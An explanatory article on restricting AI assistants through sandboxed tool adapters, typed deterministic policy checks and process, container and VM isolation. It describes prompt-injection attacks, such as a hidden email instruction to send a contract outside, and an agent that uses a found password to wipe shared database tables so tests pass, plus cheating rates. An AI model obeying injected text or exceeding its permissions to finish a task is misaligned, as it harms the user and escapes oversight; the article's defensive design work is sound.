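# Sandboxed tool adapters for AI assistants: restricting email, calendars, file systems and shell access

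## How an assistant acts through tools, and how its actions go wrong

An AI assistant is a program in which a language model handles requests made in ordinary language, such as finding a message or moving a meeting. The model only produces text, so to reach a mailbox or a disk the assistant needs tools, which are software that carries out requests the model writes. One way to limit those requests is a sandboxed tool adapter, an ordinary program between the model and a service that checks each request and carries out only those it permits. The adapter runs in a sandbox, where outside software restricts the files, network connections and processes it can use. The approach borrows heavily from operating-system security, where engineers have worked since at least the 1970s on running useful programs without giving them full access.

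### The agent loop

An assistant that works through a task in several steps is an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task is done. This loop starts when the software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model takes as input. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. Sometimes the model outputs a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, such as `read_calendar(day="Thursday")`. The software parses the call, runs the matching code with whatever login it holds for the calendar, and adds the result to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and may call another tool. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call.

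In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the surrounding software, which they call the harness. The model proposes actions, and the harness executes them, stores the task's state and returns observations. They stress that the model does not by itself define which actions are permitted.

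Nothing changes in the user's mailbox while the model is generating text. As Brooker argues in *Agent Safety is a Box*, running a model has no effect on the world until a tool acts on the output. The software that executes a tool call can also refuse it. The data that tools return to the model is more troublesome. When the assistant fetches an email, the text goes into the context next to the user's own instructions, so whoever wrote the email has supplied part of the model's input.

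Suppose Ines, who manages a software project at a small company, has an assistant with four tools: her mailbox, her calendar, a project folder (code, contracts and notes) and a shell (a program that runs typed commands on her computer). Whoever installed the assistant signed it in as Ines because that was quickest. So it can read ten years of her mail, write to anyone, delete any calendar event and run any command she could.

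### Three causes of a harmful call

On Monday Ines asks for a summary of her unread mail. One message, apparently from a supplier, ends with an instruction in white type on a white background for any assistant handling the mailbox to send the current contract to an outside address for verification. The model produces a call that sends it. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The name comes from SQL injection, in which characters typed into a web form end up running as a database command. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for hostile text from the user, but the danger to Ines comes from what other people send her.

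On Tuesday she asks the assistant to cancel lunch with Daniel. She has meetings with two Daniels that day, and the assistant's tool call deletes a contract review with the wrong one. Nine people receive a cancellation. No attacker was involved. The model was following a legitimate request and picked the wrong event, an honest mistake that a new secretary might make.

On Wednesday she asks it to get the project's tests to pass before a demonstration. One test needs a database that the assistant has no login for. The model uses the shell to search her home directory, finds her own database password in an old script, logs in and wipes the shared tables so that the test can start clean. The model misread nothing, and its commands did what the plan required, but it exceeded its instructions in order to finish the task.

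Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, which describes the safeguards on the company's own assistant, identifies the same hazard. After a failed step, an agent may attempt an unsafe shortcut, such as an overly broad shell command or a change to files outside its task folder. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports a related measure, the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures show a tendency to put completion first, but they do not count breaches of permission, because an agent can cheat on a test without exceeding its permissions.

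Each cause needs a different repair inside the model. But the software that executes the call receives only a tool's name and some arguments, and nothing in `send_mail(to=..., attachment=...)` records why the model wrote it. A limit on the call therefore works the same way whatever the cause. If the mail tool can save drafts but cannot send them, the contract stays in a draft addressed to a stranger until Ines looks at it. The email would also stay a draft if the model had confused two addresses, or if it had written to a client for a password to get past the failing test.

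Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a shop whose agent issues refunds. A program outside the agent enforces two rules: no refund may exceed the original purchase price, and each order may have only one refund. The shop can therefore calculate the most it could lose on any order without knowing the latest injection techniques.

A rule that limits an assistant's actions still leaves room for attacks within those limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before it reads any data, the assistant commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry then cannot add a call or change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the email.

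### Least privilege and the confused deputy

All three of Ines's bad days depended on the assistant holding permissions that the task did not need, or needed only in part. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles, including the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An assistant summarising unread mail, for example, needs permission to read that mail, but not to send mail or use a shell. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from "an accident or error", so it did not presuppose an attacker. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused.

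The assistant's authority is also ambient, meaning that its permissions come from who runs it or how it was installed and apply automatically to every request it makes. The assistant never specifies which permission it is using or on whose behalf.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about use of the programming language to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Hardy and his colleagues gave it a licence to write files in its home directory. Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, a summary of Hardy's note, identifies that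 licence as the ambient authority in the story.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

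Hardy considered the obvious checks and found each one inadequate. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing (SYSX)BILL by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence from its installation, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A deputy in this sense is a program that acts for others with its own powers, and this one was confused about whose powers it was using.

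Tymshare first patched the system with a call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a token that permits a particular operation on particular data, and a program must present it when it acts. The compiler's installers would give it a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

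Ines's assistant is in the compiler's position. The supplier has no right to her contracts, but the supplier's message names a document and a recipient, and the assistant's login supplies the permission. The mail server accepts Ines's valid session and delivers the email, just as the operating system accepted the compiler's valid licence. If anything, the assistant is worse placed than the compiler, because Hardy's user could influence only one argument of one operation, while text in the assistant's context can influence which tool it calls and every argument of the call.

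Hardy's remedy only partly works for assistants. If an assistant receives only the capability to read unread messages for Monday's summary, it cannot send the contract, whatever the messages contain. But Ines will also ask for things that need several capabilities, such as replying to a client with a figure from the contract. The compiler's code kept the two files apart once each had its own token, but a language model has no comparable separation between the user's request and the supplier's text. It may therefore use a capability that Ines granted for her request to follow instructions in the supplier's text.

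### Instructions, training and measured rates of injection

Developers have had some success in making the model behave, which would be simpler than changing its permissions. The easiest measure is to add a line to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, telling the model to treat emails as information and never as orders. This makes the model less likely to obey a hostile email, but the line is only more text in the same context, and no component of the model checks the output against it. Google says system prompts alone cannot solve the problem.

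Training against injection changes the model itself. The developer collects attacks that worked and adjusts the model until they fail. This too only makes attacks less likely to succeed, and the attacker chooses what to try next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class both measures as heuristics that give no guarantee. They point to computer vision, where researchers have studied images altered to fool a classifier for more than a decade without finding a general defence.

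Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which such training gave a weaker defence when it drew on a larger collection of attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained one version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful attacks from an automated tool that had found 7,132, and another version on those from a tool that had found 4,282. In each version's worst test, unfamiliar attacks hijacked 19 of 40 tasks after training on the larger set and 11 of 40 after training on the smaller. The researchers think the larger set was at least partly a few tricks in many wordings.

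Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks against the trained agent succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them, so some of the gap between the two rates reflects harder cases rather than more persistent attackers.

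The best large commercial models do better than these small ones. In July 2026, Anthropic included an injection test in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the figures. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the test used 1,130 distinct attacks over 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, but TechFeed says it developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and with the British and American government institutes for AI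 testing.

Gray Swan has since published its own results, using test items it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica reports how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts: 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run. A patient attacker is likely to succeed against an assistant built on a model like Nemotron.

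How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. In a separate browser test of Opus 5, The Space Lab reports, 3.70% of attacks succeeded against the bare model, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added software that scans what the model reads and reviews risky actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the second result as a sign that the problem might be over for browsers. If the scenarios were independent samples, however, zero in 129 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Results for an older model show that the interface and the number of attempts can also make a large difference. In February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt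 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th.

Attackers can send more emails with almost no extra effort or expense, so even the best single-attempt figure, 0.2% for Opus 5, could allow many successful attacks. If that rate held in real mailboxes, one message sent to 10,000 assistants would succeed about 20 times. The number could be lower, since the benchmark uses attacks chosen because they work widely, and most hostile mail is cruder. It could also be higher if an attacker studied one particular assistant. Each successful attack would operate with whatever permissions the assistant held.

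## Typed, deterministic adapters

An adapter cuts down the permissions that a hijacked or mistaken assistant can use. It is a function of the tool call, a policy (the rules someone has written for this user and this service) and recorded state (what the adapter knows about the mailbox and about earlier calls):

`adapter(call, policy, state) → execution or refusal`

The adapter is deterministic if these three inputs determine the decision without any model judgement. Its inputs are typed if each argument must come from a declared set of values, such as dates, options on a list or identifiers that the adapter issued. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system that can also pause to ask the user. The answer can then be added to the recorded state, and the function runs again with the same two possible outcomes.

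Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, give an exact version of the decision. Their system, LeanGuard, has three kinds of rule. A permit marks an action as allowed in principle, a requirement adds a condition such as the customer's confirmation, and a forbid blocks an action outright. LeanGuard lets a call through only when

`(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no rule failed to evaluate)`

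The first term makes an operation unavailable unless someone has granted it, a rule known as deny by default. The last term deals with missing data. Suppose a rule bars the assistant from filing mail in shared folders, and the mail server's reply leaves out the sharing setting. LeanGuard treats the blank as an error and refuses to move the message, whereas a program that read the blank as "false" would treat the folder as private and move it there.

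A typed adapter doesn't help if the agent can reach the mailbox some other way. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies three classical requirements from operating-system security to tool calls: every call must pass through the checker, the agent must be unable to alter the checker, and the checker's rules must be simple enough to analyse. The adapter function can meet only the last requirement on its own. The other two depend on where the adapter runs and on the sandbox around the agent.

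### One mailbox operation, from parsing to log

On Thursday Ines asks her assistant to sort her inbox, which holds 500 messages, into 12 folders. The adapter offers the model one operation for the job, with this schema (a formal description of the arguments):

```json
{
  "name": "move_message",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "message": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^msg_[0-9a-f]{16}$" },
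      "folder": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["Accounts", "Archive", "Clients", "Contracts",
                 "Hiring", "Invoices", "Newsletters", "Press",
                 "Projects", "Receipts", "Suppliers", "Travel"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["message", "folder"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The code behind the schema has six stages. In the pseudocode below, a failed lookup, a failed `require` or missing data produces a refusal.

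```text
function move_message(raw_call, session, policy):
    try:
        # 1. Parse
        args = parse(raw_call, MOVE_SCHEMA)

        # 2. Resolve identifiers within this user's mailbox
        msg    = find_message(session.user, session.issued[args.message])
        folder = find_folder(session.user, args.folder)

        # 3. Authorise, and reserve one move in the same locked step
        lock(session.user):
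            require policy.allows(session.user, "move", msg, folder)
            require folder.is_shared == false
            require moves_reserved(session.user, last_hour) < 20
            require no_unfinished_move(msg)
            op = reserve_move(session.user, msg, folder)

        # 4. Execute, only if neither item has changed since stage 2
        status = mail.move(msg, folder,
                           if_versions = [msg.version, folder.version])
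        settle(op, status)        # "moved", "changed" or "unknown"

    on refusal r:
        status = r.code           # "malformed", "not_found",
                                  # "not_allowed", "limit", "busy"
    # 5. Build a typed result
    result = { "status": status }

    # 6. Log, then return
    log(session.user, raw_call, policy.version, status)
    return result
```

Parsing checks form alone. It rejects missing arguments, extra arguments and folder names that are not on the list.

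The second stage replaces the model's labels with the real objects they refer to. When the assistant lists the inbox, the adapter gives each message a random label and keeps a private table linking labels to messages. The pattern in the schema allows 2⁶⁴ labels, but only the 500 in the table refer to messages. The model can therefore refer to a message only if the adapter has shown it that message in this session.

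Permission still needs its own check. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to language models, and its *Tools* (2026) guidance states that such a label, or handle, "is a name, not a capability". Where users log in, the server should check the caller's permission against the handle on every call. Hardy's tokens worked differently, since whoever held one had the permission. That suits an operating system, which can stop programs from forging or copying tokens. But a label in a model's context is ordinary text, which could also arrive in somebody's email.

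The schema has no field for the user. `session.user` comes from Ines's login, through a channel that the model can neither read nor write. Phoenix warns in *How to Make Tool Calling Safe, Secure and With Guard Rails*, a practitioner's guide, that if the schema has an account field, a hostile document can cause the model to fill in someone else's account. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) likewise ignores any claim of authority inside the arguments. Phoenix also recommends putting the user into the database query itself. A program that fetches the record first and compares owners afterwards may reveal, through its error message or timing, that another customer's record exists.

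The rules in the authorisation stage can be short. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) checks the arguments and the database with small Python tests. Sankar and colleagues covered 43 customer-service tools with 45 rules in 583 lines of code.

The adapter needs a login for the mail server to execute the move. It may hold the login itself, or a credential broker may add it to the approved request, but the model never receives the login.

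`move_message` returns a single word from a fixed list, which it can do because it reports only on its own action. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, explain why this is safer than returning text. They use one model to read untrusted material and another to choose actions, and let only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a vetted list pass from the first to the second. None of these types can hold an instruction, but an attacker could spell out a message in a long array of numbers, so they also cap the length of arrays. A tool that reads email still has to return text written by strangers, even if its inputs are typed.

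A refusal should tell the model which rule the call broke, unless that would reveal sensitive information. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions when it received bare denials. When denials included the rule and a hint, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across the five models tested, agents later met the missing condition and properly completed 48 denied actions, compared with 34 after bare denials.

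The log records refused calls as well as executed ones. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping the full arguments of every call, so that attempted injections are visible and investigators can reconstruct an incident. The log needs protection too, because it holds private data.

### Repeated calls and changing state

The reservation in stage 3 guards against an ordinary network failure, in which the adapter sends the mail server a command and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The server may or may not have carried out the command, and an agent trying to finish its task will tend to retry. Retrying is harmless if the action was moving a message, but harmful if it was paying an invoice.

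LeanGuard therefore records a reservation before it runs the tool, and afterwards records success, failure or an unknown outcome. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the reservation and any quota the operation used, and does not retry the operation automatically. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) follows the same scheme with a counter of permitted uses. The system deducts a use if the action succeeds, returns it if there is proof that nothing happened, and otherwise holds it until the system can establish what took place. As a result, a legitimate action sometimes stays blocked until someone has checked the outcome.

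Checking the quota and reserving a use have to happen as one step. If two calls arrive together and each reads a count of 19, both pass the check against a limit of 20 and the total becomes 21. The lock in the pseudocode prevents this. Li and colleagues' monitor also makes the check and the reservation atomic, so no other call can run between them.

The mailbox can also change between the check and the action, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, Ines might share "Suppliers" with a contractor after the assistant lists the folders but before it asks to move a contract there. Stage 2 rereads the sharing setting, so the adapter refuses. That still leaves a gap of a few milliseconds between stages 2 and 4. To close it, the adapter passes along the version numbers it saw, and the mail server makes the move only if both are still current. Many services don't offer this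 kind of conditional operation, and with those the adapter can shorten the gap but not remove it.

Approvals go stale in the same way. LeanGuard ties each approval to the exact action, its arguments and a fingerprint of the relevant state, and accepts it only once. If Ines approves one move, that approval does not cover a different folder or a second attempt.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines a longer gap, in which an agent checks something with one tool call and acts on it with a later one. Its most direct remedy is to replace the two tools with a single fused tool. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, combining fused tools with rewritten prompts and monitoring lowered the rate of these flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8% on a test of 66 tasks. The gain is modest, perhaps because much of the method still relies on models.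 Rewritten prompts only influence the agent's plan, and GPT-4o identified the risky tool pairs. An adapter's developer can find these pairs by reading the code and put the check inside the operation from the start, as `move_message` does.

### What determinism covers

Determinism makes the decision repeatable. Sankar and colleagues replayed the logs of their customer-service runs and reproduced all 7,720 of LeanGuard's decisions. After an incident, an engineer can replay a single call in the same way and find the rule that allowed it. The log also has to store the time of day, because an hourly limit depends on it.

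LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only when the policy, read as a logical formula, allows it. On simulated tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. Guarded agents necessarily carried out none, since LeanGuard runs only the calls it has admitted.

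The proof does not show that the policy is right. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that an enforcement layer with no judgement will execute a policy's defects "exactly as written". A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote down, a limit that *Agenra* (2026) states for its own verified core.

The adapter's determinism does not extend to the model's choices either. When Ines asked the assistant to cancel lunch with Daniel, a calendar adapter would have given her two meetings different identifiers, but the model could still have picked the contract review. If the policy allowed the assistant to cancel that meeting, the adapter would have cancelled it every time the model picked it.

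A typed, deterministic adapter also can't guarantee that an outside service returns correct data. *Agenra* describes a monitor that looks up an address in a company directory. If an attacker has altered the directory, the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly but still sends the message to the wrong person.

An agent can cause harm without using a tool that changes anything. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against a collection of prompt-injection attacks, with a policy that allowed the agent only to read. In all 289 attack runs that still succeeded, the agent had made either no permitted call or only reads, and the harm came from what it told the user. For example, it misreported a bill or asked for passport details on a false pretext.

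### Constrained output, classifiers and MCP servers

Model providers offer structured outputs, which force the model's text into a given schema. This reduces malformed calls at the parsing stage, but it constrains only their form. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, while hostile text elsewhere supplies a different account. The agent calls the expected tool with the expected amount, and every field is well formed, but the money goes to the attacker. ToolFence catches the substitution because, before paying, it compares the recipient with a value from the user's request or from a source the user designated.

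Sankar and colleagues report that LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in the customer-service tasks, only 17 of which had arguments that failed the schema, which suggests that a form check alone catches little. Another 534 were calls to tools that the agent had no permit to use, and 572 lacked authority, often because the customer had not confirmed the change or did not own the record. The figures come from a single family of models, and the split also depends on the schema. If the schema lists only permitted folders, for example, a request for any other folder fails the form check. But a fixed schema cannot check whether the customer has confirmed a change or the agent has already made it, because it does not record those events.

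A call classifier is a model that reads a proposed call, often with the surrounding conversation, and estimates whether the call is acceptable. With fixed settings, it might always return the same answer to the same input, which would make it deterministic in the mathematical sense. It would still lack the predictability that matters here, because nobody can work out in advance which calls it will pass, and an attacker can keep rewording a call until it passes.

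Model-based checking is also slower. *NOMOS* reports a test of a reimplemented model-based verifier on 250 simulated airline conversations. The verifier made 347 additional model calls and lengthened the average run by 74%, whereas a deterministic gate took microseconds and made no model calls. However, a classifier can assess a request that no rule anticipated, while a fixed policy can only refuse it or allow it by default. Li and colleagues combine the two approaches. A model that sees only the user's request and vetted tool descriptions drafts the permissions, deterministic code checks each call against them, and a second model reviews calls that no permission covers. If the second model approves a permission by mistake, the deterministic code still enforces it.

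An MCP server is the easiest of the three to mistake for an adapter because it occupies the same position, offering tools to a model in the standard format and receiving the model's calls. The specification says that servers must validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but nothing in the format shows a client whether a particular server does so. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* says that the specification leaves validation and authentication largely undefined, and calls for compulsory lists of allowed values and maximum lengths. The American NSA also judges that the specification falls short on key security and privacy protections.

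*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* found that inadequate input validation was the main cause of the flaws it catalogued. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 public internet servers, most of which lacked credentials for OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) traces many failures to the design of the tools, such as destination fields that accept any value and policies stated only in a tool's description, where they constrain the model no more than a system prompt does.

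An MCP server can be an adapter if its author writes all six stages. For servers that lack some of these stages, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, specifies a separate program that sits in front of the server to intercept calls, limit their rate and keep an audit record. The gateway can check only what the server's schema exposes, and some schemas expose very little.

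### How far types narrow a call

`move_message` lets the model choose one of 500 messages and one of 12 folders. That makes 500 × 12 = 6,000 possible calls, so each call can carry log₂ 6,000 ≈ 12.6 bits of information. A free text field of 2,000 characters, each drawn from the 95 printable symbols on an English keyboard, can carry 2,000 × log₂ 95 ≈ 13,140 bits. The model would need about 1,047 moves to express as much as it can by filling that field once.

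The bit count measures how much of the model's output, and so of an attacker's influence over it, can reach the service. It doesn't measure harm, since a tool whose only argument is a true-or-false `delete_everything` carries just one bit. The count also shows whether a program can check every possible input. A test program can try all 6,000 moves in a moment and confirm that none deletes a message or places one in a shared folder, but no program could try all 95²⁰⁰⁰ strings.

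That assurance holds only for a single call. Twenty moves allow 6,000²⁰ sequences, roughly 3.7 × 10⁷⁵, or 251 bits. That is enough for 38 characters of free text, which could leak a password to an outsider who can watch the moves. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of arrays to close the same gap. Aplainer danger is that the harm from permitted moves adds up. One wrong move misfiles one message, which Ines may never notice. Twenty could put every message about a contract dispute under "Newsletters", and 500 would empty the inbox, even though each call passes every check on its arguments.

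Types cannot prevent this, because each call looks the same as the one before, so the adapter has to count moves. With a limit of 20 moves an hour, a hijacked assistant needs at least 24 hours to clear the inbox, which gives Ines a working day to notice. The count should cover the preceding 60 minutes, since a counter that resets on the hour would allow 20 moves at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. Under the same limit, Ines's own request takes just as long. She could raise the cap for this job, or the adapter could offer a batch operation that shows her the whole list before it moves anything.

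### Fields that stay wide

The Model Context Protocol's documentation includes a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs instructions on a database. It has two string fields, `region` and `query`. Restricting `region` to a short list of values would be easy but add almost no protection, because `query` accepts any instruction the database understands, including one to delete a table.

A field called `command` has the same defect. The shell runs its contents as a program, so declaring it a string or limiting it to 200 characters does not make it safe. LeanGuard refuses a call if it cannot determine what the call would do. In the prompt-injection tests, it refused 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands.

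The file system interprets file paths, so `notes/../contracts/draft.txt` begins in the notes folder and ends outside it. Adapter authors often leave paths as plain strings because they look like names. For existing files, the adapter can issue identifiers, as it does for messages. The model has to choose a name for a new file, but the adapter can limit that name to a few dozen letters and digits and require the file to be in a folder that already has an identifier. The adapter still has to resolve the path itself before it opens anything.

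The risk of a search query depends on where its text is sent. Searching Ines's own mailbox changes nothing, though a search for "password reset" will find messages that the task did not need. Typed filters for sender, date range and folder can replace much of the query, with one short field for text and a cap on the number of results. If that field is sent to a web search engine, the text leaves the company. Sixty characters can carry about 394 bits, more than the 20 moves can.

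The body of an email has to be free text, since writing it is the reason for using a language model. A person reads the body and may act on it, even though no software executes it. The adapter can restrict only what surrounds the text, for example by taking the recipient from a list and saving a draft instead of sending the email.

One wide field can make a schema permissive even if its other fields are strict. If a developer adds an optional `comment` of up to 2,000 characters to `move_message` so that the assistant can explain its filing, the capacity of a call rises from 12.6 bits to about 13,152, even though both original fields are as strict as before. This matters little if the comment goes into a private log. But if the mail system shows the comment to everyone who can open the folder, the assistant can now send them messages.

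## Isolated environments for tools

Ines's mailbox can be at risk even if `move_message` has no bugs, because an adapter also runs a lot of code that its author did not write. Suppose the mail adapter also extracts text from attachments so that the assistant can read an invoice. It passes each PDF to a library with a bug that lets a specially made file run any code the sender chooses. That code runs inside the adapter, with the adapter's mail login and the same access to the computer as Ines. The schema, the policy and the hourly limit have no effect on it because it makes no tool calls.

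A tool can also be unsafe with no attacker involved. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, but whose code also sends the tool's name and the size of the text to a metrics service. On a confidential project, even that could be a leak, and neither the model nor the user could learn of it from the description.

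Other tools run unfamiliar code on purpose. A test runner, for example, executes whatever is in the project folder, including packages that strangers published. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists packages with harmful code, build scripts with security holes, and prompt injection among the threats whose damage a sandbox can limit.

A sandbox restricts all this code without anyone having to predict what it will do. It can also stop the agent from altering the adapter or bypassing it. With an unrestricted shell, Ines's assistant could rewrite the adapter's policy file or find the mail login and contact the mail server directly.

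### Levels of isolation

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernels are large and have bugs, and a program that exploits a bug can escape restrictions the kernel is supposed to enforce. The levels of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the confined program can reach.

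The lightest form of isolation restricts an ordinary process. On Linux, bubblewrap starts the program in namespaces, which are private views of the machine's files, processes and network. If bubblewrap leaves a directory out of the view, the program cannot open it by path. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process permanently give up access to parts of the file system, for itself and for any process it starts. Seccomp, another kernel feature, rejects system calls the program should not need. On macOS, Seatbelt limits a process to the operations its profile permits. With all of these, the program still runs on the host's kernel.

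A container uses namespaces too, but it usually comes with its own file system, so the program sees a separate small installation of Linux. The program's system calls still go to the host's kernel. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent", and its hardened example changes many defaults by removing special privileges, making the system files read-only, cutting off the network, and capping the container at 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. A container with someone's home directory mounted in it could easily protect less than a well-configured bubblewrap sandbox.

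gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Hostile code would have to break gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. Software on the host called a hypervisor creates the machine and imitates devices such as its disk. A bug in the virtual machine's kernel does not directly expose the host, but a bug in the hypervisor might. For this reason Anthropic says that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, and it rates both "excellent (with correct setup)". The usual ranking of virtual machines above gVisor is therefore less certain than the rest of the ranking.

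The costs below are Anthropic's estimates.

| Level | Shared with the host | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files the rules leave visible | Very low overhead; some tools fail |
| Container | The kernel, and any mounted directories | Low overhead; more configuration |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, and any mounted directories | About 0% for pure computation; simple system calls about 2 times slower; heavy opening and closing of files up to 10–200 times slower |
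| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and physical hardware, and any mounted directories | High overhead in general; Firecracker, a stripped-down type, starts in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory |

The right level of isolation depends on the work. Ines's mail adapter mostly waits for the mail server, so she would hardly notice gVisor's delays, but a test suite that opens thousands of small files could become unusable. Full virtual machines can also strain a laptop. Willison (2026), in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, reproduces an Anthropic employee's statement about Claude Cowork, the company's desktop assistant. Cowork used to run its tools in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed.

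### Claude Code's command sandbox

Claude Code is Anthropic's developer agent. It writes, runs and tests code, usually through a shell. Its built-in sandbox uses the lightest level of isolation, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox encloses each shell command the model runs and every process the command starts. The operating system enforces the limits while the command runs, so they hold even if the command does something its name does not suggest.

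The user has to turn on Claude Code's sandbox. If the sandbox fails to start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. An organisation that relies on the sandbox needs the setting that makes the program exit instead.

Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more tightly than reading. A command can write to the project's working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, except for certain configuration files. It can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. Users can block reads of particular files, or of their home directory outside the project, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

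For the network, the sandbox removes the direct route altogether. On Linux the command runs in a network namespace with no connection to anything outside it. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. The proxy is a program that runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox, and forwards traffic to the internet on the command's behalf. A connection goes through these steps:

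1. Claude Code sets environment variables that tell the command where to find the proxy.
2. The command asks the proxy for a host by name, such as a package registry.
3. The proxy compares the name with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty, and a list of denied ones.
4. If the name is on neither list, Claude Code usually asks the user.
5. Once the name has passed, the proxy looks up its address and refuses if the name leads only to local addresses, such as those of the user's own machine.

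Without step 5, someone who controlled an allowed domain name could point it at a private service on the computer, and the proxy would connect the command to that service.

Programs that ignore the proxy environment variables, including most database drivers and the remote login program `ssh`, cannot connect at all, even to an allowed host. The design gives up some compatibility so that programs cannot bypass the checks. In a container, a developer can get the same effect by disabling the network and mounting a socket (a local communication channel) that leads only to a proxy on the host.

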